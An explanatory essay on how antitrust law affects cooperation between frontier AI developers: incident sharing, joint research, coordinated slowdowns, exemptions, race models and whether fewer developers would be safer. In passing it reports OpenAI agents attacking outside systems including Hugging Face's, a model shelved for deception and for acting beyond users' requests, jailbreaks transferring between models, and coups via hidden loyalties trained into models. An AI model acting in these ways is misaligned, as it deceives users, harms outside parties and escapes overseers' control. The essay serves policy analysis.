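In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, during a test. A report on how they did it would help other developers fix similar faults without revealing OpenAI's prices. American authorities said in 2014 that a similar practice, sharing technical information about cyber threats, was unlikely to break antitrust law. Developers could share such reports through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and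 Google. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details are public.

The danger is that the conversation moves from the fault to the company's plans. If OpenAI added that it would hold back its next model until March, its competitors would learn that they needn't hurry.

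Developers can also do safety research together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misbehaviour. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a project don't face triple damages over it. The EU automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The leading developers may well exceed that, in which case they would have to meet the four conditions.

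Joint research can make products less safe if it removes the reward for being first. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. They had allegedly agreed to install new devices only on a common date, so no company could win customers with a cleaner car. They settled without admitting the allegations. AI developers could avoid this problem by letting each company adopt a new safeguard as soon as it works.

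Common testing standards would let customers and governments compare models, but whoever writes the test can exclude a rival. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared that the national electrical code would approve plastic pipe. They said plastic was a fire hazard and recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code. The plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give one of the steel companies immunity from antitrust law. A group of frontier developers could similarly write a safety test that only models hosted on their own servers could pass, which would exclude open-weight models even if some of them were safe.

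Agreed release conditions carry more legal risk because they restrict what customers can buy. For example, developers might promise not to release any model that could help an amateur make a virus until its safeguards had passed an outside test. In the best European precedent, washing machine manufacturers with more than 90% of the European market agreed to stop making the least efficient models. The Commission exempted the agreement in 1999, partly because buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. AI developers would find it harder to show that their own customers benefited overall, but a narrow condition would at least leave them free to compete to meet it first.

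A joint slowdown is the legally riskiest form of cooperation because it limits competition over the quality of the models. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Irish beef processors had restricted competition by object when they planned to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter, even though they said the industry had too many slaughterhouses. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers hadn't fixed prices, but limiting technical development was enough to break competition law.

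The antitrust risk of a slowdown depends on how it is arranged. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge, but each has an incentive to continue. A formal contract would commit them to stopping, but it would also be a plaintiff's best evidence. Under an intermediate version, each developer hires the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

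### The dispute over pacing the frontier

In June 2026, Anthropic said that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading developers then signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

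On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay proposes that every developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its competitors did not. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

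Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before beginning, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California on 18 September (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). They want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok across the United States, and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to competitors agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability",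 not to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, is afraid of AI and said it "could kill us all" if private deals between companies control its safety.

The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. Praising a competitor's essay is not normally a commitment to do what it proposes, and Amodei had left the limits to be worked out later, with government support. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement, whose signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This could help them, because if no developer would slow down alone, a slowdown by all four would suggest an agreement. But asking the government for help is legal, as the plaintiffs accept. Anthropic and OpenAI also released stronger models in November, so subscribers may struggle to show they lost anything.

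The lawsuit is still at an early stage. Even a weak case can deter cooperation, because antitrust damages are tripled and each defendant can be liable for the full amount. If developers agreed to a slowdown that made a subscription worth $2 less per month to each of 20 million Americans for a year, subscribers would lose $480 million, and the developers would owe $1.44 billion if they lost in court.

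On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is now Trump's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

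Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The reported terms don't include a slowdown, so signing the accord was much less risky than agreeing to one. But Trump's signature would not protect the companies if they went beyond those terms in their meetings. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that government officials knew about their programme and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could authorise it.

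The companies did ask Congress, as well as federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That goes much further than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Investors call a lasting advantage over competitors a "moat", so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their position. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. (The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but under consumer protection law.)

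Critics outside government made the same accusation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A company can sincerely fear a disaster and still benefit from a rule that keeps it ahead, so the terms of any exemption matter more than the motives of those requesting it.

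Senators sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but the companies were still asking for one in the autumn. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of progress. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted on 2 December that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

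### Guidance, an exemption or a mandate

Governments could make safety cooperation easier in three main ways.

| | Guidance letters | Narrow exemption | Government mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | Nobody | Nobody, except under agreements they choose to join | Every developer the law covers |
| Does it stop private lawsuits? | No | Yes, within its limits | Largely, for conduct the law requires |
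| Who supervises? | Competition authorities | Whichever body Congress chooses | A safety regulator |
| How could it entrench the leaders? | They ask first and shape the guidance | They agree on a pace that preserves their lead | They can afford the compliance costs more easily |

Guidance is the quickest option. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. During the Covid pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The agencies could also issue general guidelines. In 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones. In Lawfare in March 2026, Felstead suggested that the agencies promise to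 judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted guidance instead. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate under existing law than the argument about a waiver suggests.

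This seems right for incident reports, research and open testing standards. But guidance can't make a joint slowdown legally safe, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't bind subscribers or state governments. The letter may not be a neutral judgement either, and a developer on good terms with the White House might find it easier to get one. Stanley Woodward, a senior political appointee, took direct control of the department's antitrust division in mid-2026 and later said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*.

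An exemption passed by Congress could stop private lawsuits as well. One model is the Defense Production Act, which the government used in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. Officials had to attend the meetings, and the Attorney General had to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. An AI exemption could copy those rules, expire after a year or two, and exclude discussion of prices or customers.

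How the exemption defined a slowdown would greatly affect competition. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 170 on a capability index and gains 14 points a year, while a rival's scores 165 and gains 20. The rival will catch up in ten months. If both agree to gain no more than 7 points a year, the leader stays five points ahead for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree instead that nobody will go above 175 until outside evaluators approve, the rival can draw level in six months. A ceiling is easier to reconcile with competition than a limit on annual gains, although the developer that reaches the ceiling first loses more by waiting.

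An American exemption also wouldn't protect the developers in Europe, where their agreement would affect millions of customers. European officials may be reluctant to help. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the EU chief's view that competition in AI reduces risk. It also reports that an American official was more cautious, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Developers might therefore need approval from several authorities that apply different tests.

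A mandate avoids most of these problems because the developers wouldn't have to agree on anything. If a law made them stop work on a model that crossed a dangerous threshold, each would be obeying the law, and Felstead considers this the cleanest solution. It would also bind a developer that had refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei had already proposed a version in June. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would have to undergo outside tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

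Such a law could still favour large companies. If the tests cost $50 million a year, they would add 0.1% to the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but more than 2% to a newcomer's compute budget of $2.1 billion. The government could reduce the difference by paying for the tests or charging each developer in proportion to its compute. Exempting small developers would be risky, because a small company can also train a dangerous model, especially if it starts from a larger company's open weights.

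## Would less concentration make frontier AI safer?

People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about whether more frontier developers would make one more likely. Some mainly worry that competing companies will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Others worry that one company or government will gain more power than anyone can check. Most competition remedies spread power more widely, so they could reduce the risk of a developer becoming too powerful to check but increase the temptation to cut corners.

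### How concentration could be dangerous

Anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and if enough of them refuse, they can usually stop a coup. Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing these people's work. A leader could openly demand AI systems that obey only that leader. An insider at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model before an army or ministry adopts it. Or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover or break into military computers.

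Competition helps most against hidden loyalties in AI systems and exclusive access to them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, points out that rival developers employ many of the people skilled enough to expose a plot to seize power with AI. Rivals also have a reason to look for one. A company with strong competitors must keep selling its best systems to hold on to its customers, while a monopolist can more easily keep them for itself. Nobody has tried to seize a country this way, so the argument depends on how many soldiers and officials AI could replace. Such a takeover wouldn't require anyone to lose control of the AI, because it would be doing what its owner wanted.

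Concentration could also weaken the government's ability to enforce safety rules. Vipra and Korinek expect lobbying to increase with the amount of money at stake. Dependence may be an even bigger problem, because a regulator can hardly suspend a company's model after an accident if hospitals, banks and the tax office all run on it. With four suppliers, it could suspend one and let customers move to the others. But several companies can also lobby together, as the developers did when they asked Congress for an antitrust exemption.

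Organizations that all rely on one model also share its faults, including any damage from someone tampering with its training data. Suppose any model has a 10% chance each year of a fault that takes it offline for a week. If all hospitals use the same model, there is a 10% chance each year that they all lose it at once. If they split equally among four models with unrelated faults, the chance that all four fail in the same year is only one in 10,000. The chance that at least one fails is 34%, but the hospitals whose models still work could help the others.

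Faults in different models aren't fully independent. Vipra and Korinek cite 2023 research in which attacks developed using Meta's published model weights also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's chatbot. Developers that rent from the same cloud provider may also lose service together if it has an outage.

A monopolist might not slow AI development. Vipra and Korinek warn that a few very profitable developers could progress faster than a larger number of poorer ones, because they could spend more on research and put pressure on chip suppliers. If more capable models are more dangerous, faster progress would leave society less time to prepare.

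### How concentration could help

A company without close rivals can delay a release without losing many customers. Vipra and Korinek therefore think a responsible monopoly could be preferable to breakneck competition, since it would give society time to understand and regulate AI. Their argument depends on the monopoly being responsible, and competition law cannot ensure that the most careful company wins.

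They also suggest that a large producer may give more weight to the harm it causes. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. The accident would scare customers away from every developer's products and cost the industry $20 billion, so the safeguard saves an expected $2 billion. A monopolist would buy the safeguard because it would gain the whole $2 billion, but one of five equal developers might not, since it would gain only $0.4 billion.

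This works only for losses that fall on the industry. If the accident also did $100 billion of damage to people who had never bought an AI product, the monopolist would have no more commercial reason than a small company to prevent that damage. A law could make developers pay for it, but a small developer might go bankrupt before paying in full, which is another argument for large ones.

Concentration might also reduce the risk of theft. If each developer independently has a 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen, five developers with equally dangerous models face a 23% annual chance of at least one theft, compared with 5% for a single project. However, Forethought notes that a single project would be a more attractive target, and it could end up with more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. Governments could also provide strong security to several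 developers.

A regulator can watch a few developers more closely than many. With 60 inspectors, it could put 20 in each of three companies, but only three in each of 20 companies. If only one developer remained, though, the regulator would have no other company to compare it with. If that developer claimed that a safeguard was technically impossible, no competitor could prove it wrong by building one.

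### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about cutting corners mathematically, as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

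Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the other important number, µ, is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Start with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway in a fraction 1/n of cases, and its AI is now more dangerous in those, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium, the gain equals the cost:

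se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. With five teams, each gains as much from skimping on safety as it would with two, but it expects to win only one time in five, so the danger of its own AI weighs less in its decision.

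Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a fierce race (µ = 1, e = 1) and a milder one (µ = 5, e = 0.5):

| What each team knows | Fierce race, two teams | Fierce race, five teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
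| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

The result reverses in the milder race when teams know only their own capability. Strong teams then choose complete safety, and only weak ones take risks. With five teams, it is much less likely that all are weak, so the winner is usually strong and careful.

When every team's capability is public, the risk depends on how far the best team is ahead. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In the milder race, where e is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety, but a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of only 0.5. Adding teams makes a small lead more likely.

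Frontier AI probably resembles the bottom row most, because outsiders can test a new model within days of its release, though they can't test models a company keeps to itself. Under the race model, a competition remedy that helped the second-best developer catch up could therefore make the race more dangerous, even without adding a new developer.

However, the model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release a new AI system every few months and can lose customers after an accident. It includes no regulator, and it assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but many businesses will pay more for a reliable system. The model also counts any working AI as a success, even if its owner uses it to overthrow a government, so it can't show whether one developer would be safer overall than five.

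*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a later model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and examines the effect of changing the price of compute. In this model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, but subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. A government that wanted to help a careful newcomer obtain chips would therefore need to consider how other developers would respond. Both models are more useful for showing how a policy could backfire than for predicting how often it would.

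### What OpenAI did under pressure

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). This is some evidence that a real developer might respond to competition much as Armstrong and colleagues feared, since one careless developer could give the others a reason to lower their standards.

OpenAI became more cautious in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also used extra compute for monitoring, equal to roughly 20% of what it used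 to run the monitored models. It described the "great cost and delays" of making its research more secure. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company had moved resources towards safety.

Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that one of the new models, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls for stronger safeguards because of this, but the company still released the model that month.

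OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

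This is good evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. OpenAI was in a close race with Anthropic and Google, and it gave up a release that would probably have put it further ahead. But the decision was easier than it looks, because OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra and still had one of the best models in the world to sell. It was also short of compute, so an even better model might have brought in customers it couldn't serve. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing ones were using Astra so heavily.

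A model that deceives its users is also a bad product. OpenAI would face a harder choice over a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to people who don't use it, particularly if Anthropic were six months ahead. In this case, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November and was roughly level with Anthropic again. The public also hears about cancelled releases far more often than rushed ones.

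*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and its proposal that all developers prove their safeguards work before passing agreed capability thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement that contains the proposal, also credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Governments could address both concerns by keeping several developers in the market and making them all follow the same safety rules, which would reduce the reward for cutting corners without giving one company control.

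### One project or several?

Some people want to go much further and combine the leading developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. OpenAI's charter, as Felstead quotes it, points in this direction by committing the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first.

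A single Western project would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit may be smaller than it first appears, because regulation could slow a race between several projects and competition sometimes improves safety. For example, companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and they have a reason to look for faults in each other's models.

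The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and pooling their chips in a joint project would gain them another six. They could then pause for up to a year at a dangerous moment without falling behind. But if China pooled its own chips in response and also gained six months, the American lead would still be six months, and both countries would reach the dangerous moment sooner. Bureaucracy might also slow the joint project, or its leaders might find it politically hard to pause after promising voters that they would beat China.

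Forethought's biggest concern is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would probably work closely with the American government, would have no Western competitor able to expose its mistakes, and would have little reason to sell its best systems to others. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and could ban the project from lobbying. But a future government could abolish these rules, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products whatever the rules are.

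Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be a mistake, but stresses that the question is very uncertain. I think another reason not to centralise is that governments can merge several projects later if racing turns out to be the greater danger, but may be unable to break up a single project that already controls the most powerful AI in the world. This argument is weaker if a disaster could come before governments had time to merge the projects.

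An international project could answer some of the objections about power, since no single president would control it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the advantages and disadvantages, and finds that the main benefits would come from the project's monopoly on AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that whoever first builds AGI might become something like a world government. If so, it would be better for a coalition of democracies, rather than a private company, to run the project, under a temporary arrangement that gave each member a fixed share of the votes. The coalition would need to offer other countries major benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty.

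Competition authorities don't have to decide whether a single frontier AI project would be safer than many competing developers. They have no power to create a single project, and merger control would normally stop the leading developers from combining, so governments would need new laws or treaties to create one. An authority is more likely to face a choice between, say, four frontier developers and six. Arguments about one developer versus many are only a rough guide to that choice, because four developers already race each other and provide some check on each other's power.

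### What each remedy would change

Competition remedies affect safety in at least three separate ways. They can change how many developers reach the frontier, how many people can use dangerous capabilities, and how much power the leading companies have over everyone else.

| Remedy | Number of frontier developers | Users with dangerous capabilities | Leader's power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
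| Easier switching | Little change | Little change | Lower |
| Access to distribution, such as choice screens | Slightly higher in time | Little change | Lower |
| Sharing search data | Little change | Little change | Slightly lower, mainly in search |
| Access to compute | Higher, if the newcomer has enough money | Higher, if its safeguards are weak | Lower, especially for chip and cloud companies |
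| Paid access to models | Little change, or lower | Higher, unless someone screens customers | Lower, though customers still depend on the leader |
| Sharing weights | Higher for a while | Much higher, and hard to reverse | Much lower for that model |
| Blocking mergers | Higher, unless the target then fails | Little change | Stops it growing through that deal |
| Separating businesses | Unclear | Little change | Lower |

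Making it easier for customers to switch developers could worsen racing, even though it neither creates a developer nor gives anyone a new capability. Suppose a developer delays a model by three months to fix a safety problem. It might lose 3% of its customers if switching is hard, but 20% if they can switch in an afternoon. Easy switching also lets customers abandon a careless developer, so the overall effect depends on how much they know and care about safety. Better information about models' faults would therefore make this remedy safer.

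Access to distribution, for example through a choice screen, could bring a developer more customers and more income for its next training run. This would probably have little effect on the number of developers, because most of the assistants likely to benefit belong to companies that already train frontier models or rent access to them.

Access to compute has the clearest effect on the number of frontier developers, and it also gives governments an unusually good opportunity to add safety conditions. Governments could require a newcomer that wants a reserved share of scarce chips to pass the same security checks and dangerous-capability tests as established developers, and the cloud provider could stop serving it if it failed. The conditions would need to cover established developers too, because rules for newcomers alone would protect established developers from competition. Competition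 authorities would probably need a safety regulator to write the conditions.

Paid access to models might reduce the number of developers, because a company that can always rent a competitor's best model has less reason to build its own. Thousands of application makers could gain some protection from the leading developer, even as fewer companies were able to replace it. How paid access affects dangerous users depends almost entirely on how well the developer screens its customers.

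Sharing weights would immediately give the recipients a frontier model, but not the chips to train the next one. They would soon fall behind again unless an authority ordered the leader to share each new model. The danger from the extra copies would remain even after the recipients had stopped being competitive, because nobody could take the copies back.

Blocking a merger can backfire if the smaller company can't survive alone. If an authority stopped the purchase and no other investor appeared, there would be one fewer developer, and its researchers might join the would-be buyer anyway. A start-up may also find it easier to raise money if it expects a cloud provider to buy it. Hugging Face, by contrast, mainly distributes models, so blocking Nvidia's purchase of it would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged and keep Nvidia from controlling an important route to users.

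The effects of separation are hard to predict because it could take many forms. Vipra and Korinek, who would break up developers only as a last resort, suggest barring investors in frontier developers from investing in cloud computing or search. They compare this with the US law that once separated commercial and investment banking.

Separation could make developers less cautious, as well as removing some of the money that pays for frontier research. Google's AI lab can delay a model's release by a few months because search advertising funds the lab. If it were an independent company that spent $20 billion a year renting chips and sold only its models, it would find the same delay much harder to afford.
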